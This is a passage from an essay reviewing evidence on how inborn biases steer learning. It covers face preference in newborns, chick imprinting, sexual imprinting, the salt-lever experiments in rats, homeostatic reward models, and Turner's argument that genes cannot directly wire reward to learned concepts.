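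The main rival explanation was that newborns look at whatever their poor eyesight shows them best, and that a face happens to have large, high-contrast features. Kleiner tested this by separating the mix of coarse and fine detail in a picture from the arrangement of that detail. Newborns spent 69 per cent of their time looking at a face when the alternative had the same mix of detail arranged like a lattice. Morton and Johnson concluded that the arrangement matters. They also found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted babies far more strongly than their drawn face did. So something the mechanism did not evolve to find can attract newborns, as beer bottles attract jewel beetles.

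Their proposal has held up fairly well, with some changes. According to *Face Processing in Early Development*, some researchers think newborns merely prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, because they see better in the upper part of their visual field. But Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that newborns prefer faces only when the features are darker than the background, as eyes and mouths are in ordinary light. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, add that EEG recordings from newborns show no general response to top-heavy patterns. Explaining all the results by the limits of newborns' eyesight would require several filters, which together would amount to a crude face detector.

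The claim that only older structures beneath the cortex produce the newborn preference is less secure. The scalp recordings, from babies one to four days old, suggest that the cortex also responds to face-like patterns, though they locate activity only approximately. Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces conflict. In one, the monkeys preferred faces to objects when they first saw them, and after a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, they were much better at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen. In another, they developed no face-selective areas in the cortex and took no interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that long deprivation may itself damage the system, which is a reason to study chicks instead. Their group found that chicks that had never seen a face have nerve cells that respond strongly to two dots above a third, and much less when the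 pattern is upside down.

The preference in newborns is also small. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 babies, 33 hours old on average, a film of a smiling face beside one of a swinging row of balls. They looked at the face about 55 per cent of the time. The two films differed in many ways, so the result gives little information about which features attracted the babies. But even a slight bias can have a large effect on learning when a baby sees faces up close many times a day, usually the same few.

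### The sensitive period

A chick can usually imprint only during a *sensitive period* of roughly its first three days. The thyroid hormone T3 plays a large part in starting this period. The level of T3 in the brain peaks just before hatching, according to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, and more flows in from the blood while the chick is imprinting. Blocking this flow prevents imprinting. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks four to six days old, which normally cannot imprint, can do so about half an hour after an injection of T3. McCabe notes that added hormone has not extended the period beyond about ten days after hatching.

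The same hormone seems to control some predispositions. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* (Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021), chicks saw one red disc that changed speed and another that moved steadily. One-day-old chicks preferred the changing disc, but three-day-olds did not. Blocking T3 production in one-day-olds removed the preference. Injecting T3 on the third day restored it, but only in females, and females injected without the hormone preferred the steady disc. Lorenzi and colleagues suspect that the needle frightened them. The first-day results are clear, but the third-day results could reflect fear and sex differences as much as the hormone. It would make sense for one hormone to control both the predisposition and the ability to learn, since reopening a chick's ability to learn would do little good without the bias that points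 it towards a hen.

Imprinting also helps to end its own sensitive period. Once a chick has a familiar object, it avoids unfamiliar ones, so it gets fewer chances to learn about anything else. It can still learn a new preference, however. When researchers gave chicks a green ball and then a blue one, or the reverse, long exposure to the second ball reversed the preference for the first. After three days alone, though, chicks tended to return to their original preference. In a later experiment with two very different objects, chicks returned to whichever they had seen first, so a liking for one colour cannot explain the return.

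### Slightly new

An imprinted preference does not grow steadily with exposure. In one experiment, chicks saw either a red or a yellow light and could then press a pedal to see one colour or the other. After 15 minutes of exposure, they pressed to see the new colour. After 30 minutes they still preferred the new colour, but less strongly, and after an hour they preferred the familiar one.

The biologist Patrick Bateson explained this with a model. As exposure continues, the familiar object becomes more attractive. So do slightly different objects, which at some point become more attractive than the familiar one. Meanwhile the chick gets better at telling things apart, so the difference that counts as "slight" keeps shrinking. When it has shrunk to nothing, only the familiar object still attracts the chick. Under natural conditions, the slightly new object would usually be the same hen from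 another angle. A chick that has seen her from behind and then goes to look at her from the side will learn what she looks like all round.

The pedal experiment also bears on whether the chick has a goal. Running towards a bright object might be a reflex, but these chicks learned an unrelated action because it let them see the object, so the sight of it worked as a reward. Showing that they had a goal in the full sense would also require a devaluation test like the one for rats with a lever.

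Chicks and ducklings can learn more than an object's appearance when they imprint. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects of the same shape later preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched one, while ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred the new mismatched pair. These results don't show whether a similar process could attach a drive to something as abstract as friendship.

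### Choosing a mate

Early experience also shapes whom many animals court as adults, which biologists call *sexual imprinting*. The ethologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches, a related species. As adults, the males preferred to court female Bengalese finches over females of their own species. Some then lived with a female zebra finch and raised young with her, but when Immelmann offered them a choice again, they still preferred Bengalese finches.

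In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep, and let the young animals mix with both species as they grew up. The adult males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after three years among their own. The females' preferences were weaker and reversed within a year or two. Because the males had grown up with both species, this is strong evidence that the mother, rather than just familiar company, sets a male's preference.

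Many experiments on birds measure only whether a female approaches a sound or works to hear it, which does not show that she prefers it sexually. Fujii and Okanoya (2022), in *Auditory and sexual preferences for a father's song can co-emerge*, therefore counted how often female Bengalese finches adopted the posture that invites mating. The ten females had grown up with their families until about 120 days old. After receiving a hormone that makes the posture more common, they adopted it more often in response to their father's song than to strangers' songs, and three never adopted it in response to a stranger's. But the birds had lived closely with only one adult male, so the experiment does not show which song they would prefer after knowing several.

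The evidence for sexual imprinting is much weaker in people. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* (Bressan, 2020) reviews it. In Hawaii, about 60 per cent of people whose parents came from different ethnic groups married into their opposite-sex parent's group. Imprinting could explain this, but so could daughters inheriting their mothers' taste in men. Two studies found that people's partners and opposite-sex parents looked alike, but other studies failed to replicate this. Judges had to pick the real partner out of four people, so the results depended heavily on who the other three were. In another study, 24 men from an Indonesian village liked faces resembling their own mothers less than other men liked those same faces.

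In Bressan's own study, 1,440 men chose between pictures of the same woman with light or dark eyes. Men whose mothers had light eyes chose light eyes more often, after allowing for their own eye colour, but the effect was weak and did not appear in men who remembered their mothers as rejecting. In an earlier study, women similarly preferred their fathers' eye colour. The agreement between the two studies is the best evidence so far for human sexual imprinting. But the preference carried over to real partners only among attractive women, and it concerns a minor feature, not the choice of species or even type of person.

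### Childhood companions

Some species avoid harmful inbreeding by preferring mates that are familiar in kind but not too familiar individually. If they simply preferred the animals they grew up with, they would mate with their siblings. Bateson found that male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from those they had grown up with, and that quail of both sexes preferred their first cousins to the birds they had grown up with, related or not. Chickens also prefer slightly unfamiliar partners, but they lose this preference if experimenters damage the IMM soon after hatching. An adult chicken therefore seems to avoid certain mates using the same memory it used as a chick to recognize whom to follow.

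In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed a similar aversion in people, and the kibbutz children whom Tooby and Cosmides mention provide one test of it. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among the second generation on the kibbutzim and found only 14 between people from the same childhood group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found a harder test in Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a baby girl and later marry her to their son. This custom pushed childhood companions to marry instead of leaving them free to look elsewhere. The couples it produced divorced much more often than couples who met as adults, and had roughly 30 per cent fewer children. One objection is that adopted daughters had low status and families often treated them badly, which could have spoiled the marriages. Wolf answered that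 the effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before about the age of three, whereas girls adopted later had the same low status but happier marriages.

The kibbutz data are easier to dispute. Men often marry women a few years younger, which rules out most women in a same-age group, and military service introduced these young people to many others just as they began looking for partners. When the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim, many remembered being attracted to someone in their group, and hardly any described aversion. The lack of marriages within these groups may therefore reflect indifference, embarrassment or group opinion as well as an evolved mechanism.

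In 2007, Debra Lieberman, working with Tooby and Cosmides, studied the cues people use to recognise siblings. They asked about 600 people how much they helped a brother or sister, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they would find sex with them. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is very good evidence that the baby is a sibling. People who had seen this were helpful to the sibling and averse to sex with them, regardless of how long the two had lived together. A younger child cannot have seen its older sibling as a newborn, and for younger siblings both helpfulness and disgust increased with the number of years the two had lived together. The answers followed these cues even when people knew that the sibling was not a blood relative.

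The same cues predicted both generosity and disgust, which is impressive because a general taboo on incest would not obviously explain why a younger sibling's willingness to donate a kidney depends on years of living together. The study still relies on self-reports, and families that stay together longer may differ in other ways. In 2010, the psychologists Chris Fraley and Michael Marks also reported results that seem to contradict Westermarck. People rated strangers' faces as more attractive after a picture of their own opposite-sex parent had flashed up too briefly to notice, and they liked faces blended with their own unless they were told about the blending. Fraley and Marks took this as evidence that culture, not aversion, keeps relatives apart. But Westermarck's claim was about people who grew up together, not strangers who look like relatives.

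### What the genome leaves to the surroundings

Genes cannot encode what a particular hen looks like, and imprinting is one solution to this access problem. The chick inherits a bias towards heads, necks and animal-like movement, a strong tendency to learn about whatever it approaches, and a period in which this learning happens. When a chick hatches, the nearest large animal is nearly always the mother who has been sitting on the egg, so the chick usually imprints on her.

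A rough detector may persist because its errors are rare. Suppose that one chick in 200 imprints on the wrong thing and dies. A mutation that gave a perfect detector with no drawbacks would raise survival by only about half a per cent and, by the fitness arithmetic used earlier, would take more than 900 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. If the mutation also lowered survival by more than that half per cent, for example by slowing the response to a real hen, it would not spread. McCabe also suspects that a brain can develop only so precise a description without having seen anything.

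Three years in a flock of sheep did not correct the preference that rams had acquired from a goat, which suggests that they had not inherited a detailed picture of a ewe. Animals may still inherit some weak preference for their own kind. Immelmann found that male zebra finches raised by one zebra finch parent and one parent of another species mostly courted zebra finches. Even this may be partly learned, because Carel ten Cate later observed that the zebra finch parent in such pairs interacted more with the young.

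A chick becomes much more selective once it has learned its object. A newly hatched chick will approach a stuffed polecat, but after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, it prefers that fowl to another with similar plumage. Chicks without an intermediate medial mesopallium (IMM), a region of the forebrain, cannot make this distinction, although they are still drawn to hens.

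## How a bodily need takes hold of something already learned

A chick needs company from the day it hatches, and within hours imprinting directs that need toward a particular object. A rat can become familiar with an object long before needing it. When the need arises, the rat might want the object at once, or only after discovering that the object satisfies the need.

Many neuroscientists have expected that an animal must experience a reward before signs of it can cause craving. In 2012 the addiction researcher Roy Wise argued that a lever or the sight of food causes craving only after an animal has associated it with the rewarding effects of food or a drug. Sodium offers a good test of this view because, although wild animals often run short of it, laboratory feed contains plenty, so a laboratory rat can grow up without ever lacking it. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (Chang and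 Smith, 2018) traces the research back to 1936, when Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands, which makes the body lose sodium. The rats immediately began drinking more salt water than plain water. But they could taste the salt, so the experiment does not show whether a lack of sodium also makes a learned sign of salt attractive.

### The lever that came before salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. They squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater through a tube into each rat's mouth, which made the rats gape in disgust. Just before every dose, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came out before a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to receive either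 solution.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that together cause a strong appetite for salt, and the next day they presented the levers without any solution.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, although none of them had yet tasted salt in the new state. Within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. From then on, all of them stayed within eight centimetres of it. Towards the end of the lever's presentations, more than 80 per cent of the rats made the tongue and paw-licking movements that rats make at a pleasant taste.

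Depletion does not seem to have just made the rats more excitable, because they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing and approached the sugar lever no more than before. Later that day the experimenters again delivered the salt solution after its lever. The rats now showed 40 times as many signs of liking it as on any earlier day, yet they were no more attracted to the lever than they had been earlier that day, before tasting the salt. Overnight they drank about 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 in their normal state.

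Five days after the salt appetite test, when the rats had recovered their sodium, Robinson and Berridge presented the lever alone again. The lever attracted the rats much less than it had during the test, although they had not tasted the very salty solution since that day. Robinson and Berridge describe this as a partial return to the earlier repulsion, so one day of wanting the lever may have had some lasting effect.

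They also examined the brains of 21 other rats for a protein that marks recent activity in nerve cells. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, the lever and the lack of sodium together raised this marker by 1,700 per cent over normal. Sodium depletion alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. The percentages are rough because the 21 rats were split into four groups.

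Chang and Smith describe a similar result with places instead of levers. Nineteen rats learned that one compartment of a box held sugar water and another held salt water. After a drug and a sodium-free diet depleted their sodium, the rats spent more time in the salt compartment than before, even though its bottle now contained no salt. They had drunk the weaker salt water voluntarily during training, so the experiment shows an increase in wanting rather than a reversal of disgust. When the experimenters used light to silence cells in a region called the ventral pallidum, depleted rats sought out the salt compartment less but still drank salt when they found it, so seeking a place for what it offers depends on activity in this region that drinking does not require.

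### Why a stored value gives the wrong answer

In the simplest models of reward learning, an animal stores one number for each cue, representing how good or bad things have been after it. Each experience moves the number a little towards the latest result:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

The learning rate of 0.2 is invented. Suppose the salt solution counts as −1 for a rat with enough sodium and +1 for a rat that lacks it. After 50 unpleasant doses, the salt lever's value is almost exactly −1. The injections do not change this value, so the model predicts that the rat will avoid the lever when it next appears. If the lever then appears ten times without salt, each result is 0 and the value rises to about −0.11, but it can never rise above zero. If the lever is instead followed by salt, which now tastes good, the value becomes positive only after the fourth dose.

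Now suppose that the rat stores what the lever predicts. After 50 pairings, it expects one dose of saltiness. The value of the lever is the expected amount of salt multiplied by what salt is worth to the body at that moment:

- before the injections, 1 × (−1) = −1
- at the first appearance afterwards, 1 × (+1) = +1

The lever that predicts sugar keeps its value because the value of sugar has not changed, and the value of the lever that predicts nothing stays at zero. This matches what the rats did.

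Kent Berridge had already worked on a formula for such jumps, published in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). It adds the logarithm of a factor κ, which represents the animal's current state, to the stored value. When the state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value doesn't change. In the paper's example, a cue for intense salt has a learned value approaching −1.3, so any κ above about 3.7 makes the cue attractive. But κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the others, and the brain cannot identify the salt lever from a stored number for how bad things have been. Robinson and Berridge therefore conclude that the rats must have used a memory of the salty taste itself.

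This memory need not involve elaborate planning. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) keeps a separate learned value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current state. It is nearly as simple as a model that stores a single number, and it can change its evaluation instantly. There is some evidence that the brain's learning signals can also change instantly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, without any new pairing of cue and food.

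### Food that a rat has to taste again

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, such as pellets, and pull a chain for another, such as sugar water. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull without any reward, as in an outcome devaluation test. Sugar water is much better than dry pellets for a thirsty rat, yet the rats worked no harder at the action that used to bring it than at the other. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did work harder for it.

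Dickinson and Balleine called this *incentive learning*, meaning that the animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews many cases of it. Rats that learned to press a lever while hungry do not immediately press less when full, and rats that learned while full do not immediately press more when hungry. Both groups adjust after eating the food in the new state. Similar results hold for changes in the value of warmth and sex, and for foods paired with illness.

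Young rats may even have to learn to seek food when they are hungry. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which rats that went without food for the first time ate much less than they needed, and ate more as they gained experience. In another study, food-deprived pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while deprived, and the same was true of water and thirst. This is surprising for such basic needs and makes the salt result more impressive.

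Rats don't always need to taste the food again before they adjust. The psychologist Robert Rescorla published evidence of this in the 1990s. Two other researchers failed to replicate the sugar-water result with a weaker solution, and so did Dickinson and Balleine. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk while thirsty. If so, the rats already knew what they needed to know when the experiment began.

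### How both results can hold

The most common explanation separates cues from actions. In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine proposed that a cue can become more or less motivating as soon as the body's state changes, without any experience of the outcome in that state. They proposed that an action depends on the value the animal assigns to its outcome. The animal has to learn that value by experience, which is called incentive learning. Pharmacological evidence supports separate processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a dopamine receptor blocker stopped a cue from making rats approach food and work harder for it, and they concluded that incentive learning depends on dopamine differently.

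In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steve Byrnes compares the two kinds of experiment and suggests that the delay before the outcome may matter more. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, salt reached the rat's mouth as soon as the lever withdrew, after about eight seconds. In the other experiments, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a food tray, and push open a flap.

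In Byrnes's account, the learning part of the brain sends several kinds of prediction to the innate part. Some are specific, such as "salty taste coming", and the innate part can compare them with what the body currently needs. But these predictions fade quickly when there are delays or intermediate steps. A more general prediction of how well things are going extends much further, but the brain has to learn from experience what is good in each state.

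One of Balleine's early results supports the idea that an action's distance from the food matters. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Opening a flap is as much an action as pressing a lever, so a simple division between cues and actions does not explain why flap opening changed immediately. The smell of food behind the flap might explain it. But in a more systematic study in 1995, Balleine and colleagues found that experience in the new state mattered only slightly for actions close to the food and more for those further away.

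Salt may also be a special case, since a lack of it can be fatal and a rat has few chances to learn about it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Robinson and Berridge note that rats have also failed to perform learned actions for salt when they first lacked sodium.

Dickinson and a colleague published an experiment in 1983 that helps separate what a rat expects from what it thinks its action will bring. In Byrnes's simplified description, salt water was behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, pressing the lever opened the water door, and the salt door opened by itself. The experimenters then made the rats sodium-deficient, closed both doors and disconnected the lever.

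If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more, but both groups pressed equally often. Pressing did increase with how much sodium the rats lacked and how much salt water they had received in training. Byrnes thinks the new need had become linked to the cage rather than to the action that produced salt. In his account, being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and they pressed the lever because it was the most obvious thing to do.

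The salt experiment also has a weakness, which Byrnes points out. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at some time, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when they lack it, and applied this to a very strong solution. Byrnes doubts this happened, and it would be a big step from a trace of salt in dry food to a taste that had always made the rats gape. Repeating the experiment with rats raised on carefully controlled sodium and no salty food would test this explanation.

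### Reward as a shorter distance from a set point

So far, "what salt is worth to the body" has been an invented number. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to calculate it. They describe the state of the body, H, as a list of quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and sodium, written h₁, h₂ and so on. Each has an ideal level, or set point, written h₁*, h₂* and so on. The *drive*, D, is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

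D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin require n to be greater than m, and m greater than 1. Suppose n = 3, m = 2, the set point for sodium is 100, and a dose of salt adds 10. A rat already at 100 moves away from its set point, so its reward is 0 − √10³, or about −32. A rat at 70 moves from a distance of 30 to a distance of 20, so its reward is √30³ − √20³, or about +75. For a rat at 90, the reward is about +32. The model therefore makes salt punishing for a rat that does not need it, and more rewarding the more sodium the rat lacks.

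It also makes needs compete. If the rat at 70 is also 40 units short of energy, the reward for the same salt falls to √(30³ + 40³) − √(20³ + 40³), or about +33, because the salt doesn't reduce the larger energy deficit. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of hunger reducing sexual behaviour in animals.

The definition has an attractive mathematical consequence. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the animal values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on, the total reward is

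(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because D₀ is already fixed, an animal that collects as much reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, with earlier deviations counting more than later ones. If γ were exactly 1, the total reward would depend only on where the body started and ended, so a rat that nearly starved along the way would score as well as one that ate regularly and ended in the same state.

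An animal has to judge food before digesting it, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates K from taste and smell. This explains why rats will work for saccharin, whose taste makes them overestimate K. It also explains why thirsty animals in a 1969 experiment learned to press a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put it straight into their stomachs. The mice came to prefer sugar water without tasting its sweetness, which suggests that the gut provides an estimate too.

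Both accounts of the lever can use this formula. An animal could store the average reward that had followed the lever, but it would then still avoid the lever when it first lacked sodium. Or it could learn to predict K and calculate the reward from its current state, as in one version of the model, and its behaviour would change at once. But if rats always did this, a rat trained while hungry should work harder for sugar water as soon as it becomes thirsty. Rats usually do not, so they seem to make this calculation only in some situations.

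### Binding by reward history and by prediction

These experiments show two ways a need can become attached to something learned. In binding by reward history, an animal in a certain bodily state wants an object because it has found the object good in that state before. For example, thirsty rats worked for sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. In binding by prediction, the animal wants whatever it expects to provide a sensation that its innate circuits link to the need. The salt lever became attractive this way, and the salt compartment probably did too.

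Byrnes retells a story about Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and set off for the watermelon stalls, because watermelon had been good when he was thirsty before. He felt ill only when he got close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he tasted it. After that experience, a person would presumably not set out for watermelon the next day.

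The two kinds of binding also fail in different ways. A rat that relies on its history of reward may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and stop only at the flap. A rat that relies on prediction may gnaw a piece of metal that contains no salt, because its need has attached to the sign of salt. The experiment does not show that the rat had any plan for getting salt itself.

Binding by prediction partly solves the access problem. The genome cannot specify a response to a metal lever in a laboratory, but it can specify a response to saltiness, because the tongue has receptors for salt. The rat learns to connect the lever with saltiness, so when it needs sodium, it is drawn to the lever. The learning comes before the need, though the circuit that makes salt attractive must already have been in place. The method works only if the cue predicts a sensation for which the genome can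 specify a response in advance. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, which leaves out social rewards and the pleasure of novelty.

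## Whether genes can attach reward to learned concepts

A rat's genes can prepare it to want salt because every rat detects salt with the same kind of receptor on its tongue, and the signal reaches much the same part of the brain. People also care about things they have no receptor for. They fear death, resent cheats and love their families, and they have to learn what death, cheating and families are. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that genes cannot connect a fear or a reward directly to concepts like these.

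### Turner's argument

Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns. But nobody can tell before training which parts of the network will encode that concept, so the engineer cannot write a program in advance that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. The argument about people has the same structure:

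1. People learn concepts such as death and family during their lives, and probably store them in the cortex.
2. The fine wiring of the cortex probably starts out more or less at random, so the neurons that come to stand for a concept differ from person to person.
3. To wire a circuit to a concept, genes would have to specify in advance where its neurons will be.
4. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death, or about family, and stays quiet otherwise.
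5. The same applies to many other thoughts, such as noticing a scam or judging that someone has higher status. Many human values and biases must therefore come from simpler inherited parts that shape what people learn.

Turner accepts that genes influence whether people fear death or love their children. His argument rules out only one mechanism, a genetically built detector for a learned thought. Genes can build detectors for things that reach the senses, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in a predictable place. For example, a circuit that responds to roughly face-like patterns could trigger reward from birth.

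Genes could attach reward to a learned concept if it formed in the same relative position in everyone's brain. For example, areas that handle edges might always lie at a certain distance from areas that handle shapes, and the concept of a person might always form a little further on. Genes could then build a circuit that checks that position. Turner objects that people born blind use their visual areas for other things, so the circuit would check the wrong place. If such a circuit were the reason people care about one another, people born blind should care less, but they don't.

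This is a good argument against a circuit that depends on the layout of the visual system, but a weaker one against a circuit that finds its target in some other way, such as by its connections to hearing and touch. Brain studies of blind people also show which regions do what, but not in enough detail to show how a concept connects to its neighbours.

Genes might also find a concept by what it responds to. They could encode a rough description of a few trees and, once the brain had matured, strengthen the connections from whichever neurons responded to all of them. For death, the description might be whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops other creatures from acting. The description can be vague because it only has to pick out the right concept from those a person has. But people also have to learn what illness is, so genes would face the same access problem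 with that concept. People may not need a special circuit to fear death, either. Anyone who wants to see their children grow up has a reason to avoid dying, and young children, who often think death is a long sleep or a journey, have to learn that it is bad.

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the genome solved the access problem in a way that AI designers could copy, it solved the problem in a way they could not copy, or it does not attach anything directly to most of the concepts people care about. More than one can be true, since genes might reach a few concepts and miss the rest. Turner thinks the third is by far the most likely, and in successive estimates put the chance that genes directly access several interesting kinds of thought at between 3 and 8 per cent.

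### The size of the genome

People often support Turner's conclusion by pointing out how little information a genome holds. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying each connection's target takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

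The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to record which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, and recording whether each one connects to each of the others takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome could hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

The calculation shows that human genes must encode rules for wiring the brain, since they cannot encode a list of its connections. But rules can produce many specific abilities. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is inborn, because many animals function well at birth or soon after. One of his examples is deer mice, whose burrows differ greatly between closely related species. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

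Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a short set of rules can encode. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They also trained a much smaller network, their stand-in for a genome, to take the labels of any two units in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the two, so that the large network developed wiring that the small one could reproduce. The small network had 322 times fewer parameters than the large one, yet the large network it generated read 94 per cent of digits correctly without any training of its own. With 1,038 times fewer parameters, the figure was 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

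The inherited skill was narrow, however. The same generated network learned to classify pictures of clothes a little more slowly than a network with random connections did. Reading digits is also much simpler than anything a person's social life requires, and a compression of 322 times is far less than 600,000 times.

The size argument does not show that genes cannot wire up one particular concept. At 37 bits each, 1,000 connections from the neurons for death to a fear circuit would take 37,000 bits, or less than five kilobytes, and the genome has room for that. But if Turner is right, those neurons have no fixed location for genes to encode.

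An objection from evolutionary psychology is that genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. Variants that happened to build better hands spread, and variants that happened to produce a fear of death could have spread the same way. This is right as an account of selection, but it doesn't explain what those variants do in a growing child. A blink reflex develops before birth by much the same steps in everyone, but a fear of death depends on a concept that a child learns years later from stories, funerals and dead birds. Its development must therefore include some way for inherited circuits to connect to learned concepts.

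### Detectors that train their own replacement

One proposal for how genes could attach reward to learned concepts is *proxy matching*. A simple inherited detector responds to something that, at a certain age, nearly always accompanies the right target. Its signal trains a learned circuit, which becomes better than the detector at recognising the target and takes over from it. In imprinting, the clearest example, a chick that starts with only a rough bias towards hen-like things ends up following one particular hen.

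A series of such steps might lead to quite abstract concepts. The essay in Asterisk describes a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. The model starts with a built-in cue for detecting when one thing makes another move, and uses it to learn what hands look like. If the model also has a built-in face detector and a built-in assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where a person is looking, so genes would not have to describe gaze direction.

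Supporters of proxy matching also use it to explain empathy, sexual attraction and jealousy, and they expect it to produce characteristic mistakes. For example, people get angry with printers, which would make sense if a crude cue for being thwarted triggered anger.

Turner replies that the good examples all start from sensory cues, which were always accessible to the genome. For a concept such as being cheated in a bargain, someone would have to name a sensory cue that reliably accompanies it in childhood, and Turner finds the suggestions so far implausible. Proxy matching also depends on ordinary surroundings, so it should fail for people who grow up in unusual ones. This prediction is testable in principle, but few people grow up in the kind of unusual surroundings that a test requires.

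### Signals from the body

Another reply starts from the order in which brains evolved. Animals had brain systems for regulating temperature, finding food and fleeing danger long before any of them had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the state of one's own body. On this view, much of what the cortex does is predict its inputs, including a racing heart or an empty stomach, so it has to learn which situations cause them. The thought of a stranger with a knife then becomes connected with the old fear circuits because it predicts what they will do, and genes do not have to specify where that thought is in the cortex.

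This would explain why the thought of danger can make a person sweat, and it resembles what the rats did when they learned that a lever predicted saltiness. But it is incomplete as a general solution. A racing heart also accompanies roller coasters, exams and first kisses, so a bodily signal alone does not single out the concept that mattered for survival. The reply also needs a bodily signal for everything that genes are supposed to make people value. Food, sex and danger have obvious candidates, but one for fairness is harder to name. When a critic presented the interoception reply as established fact, Turner asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts, and nobody in the discussion provided any.

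### How blank the cortex is

Turner's second premise is that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random. Many researchers would dispute the stronger claim that the cortex has no inherited structure. Brain-scan studies find genetic influence on the structure and activity of every part of the brain. Zador points to place cells in the hippocampus, a structure next to the cortex. Each becomes active when an animal is in a particular spot. Young rats already have these cells when they first explore outside the nest, but which cell responds to which spot depends on where the rat lives. Similarly, people and other primates have a patch of cortex that specialises in faces, and each individual learns which faces matter.

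Steve Byrnes, whose view of the brain the Asterisk essay describes, accepts most of this. He compares the newborn cortex to an untrained image-recognition network, whose designer has chosen which layers connect to which but has set the individual connections at random. The inherited layout makes some things easier to learn in some parts of the cortex.

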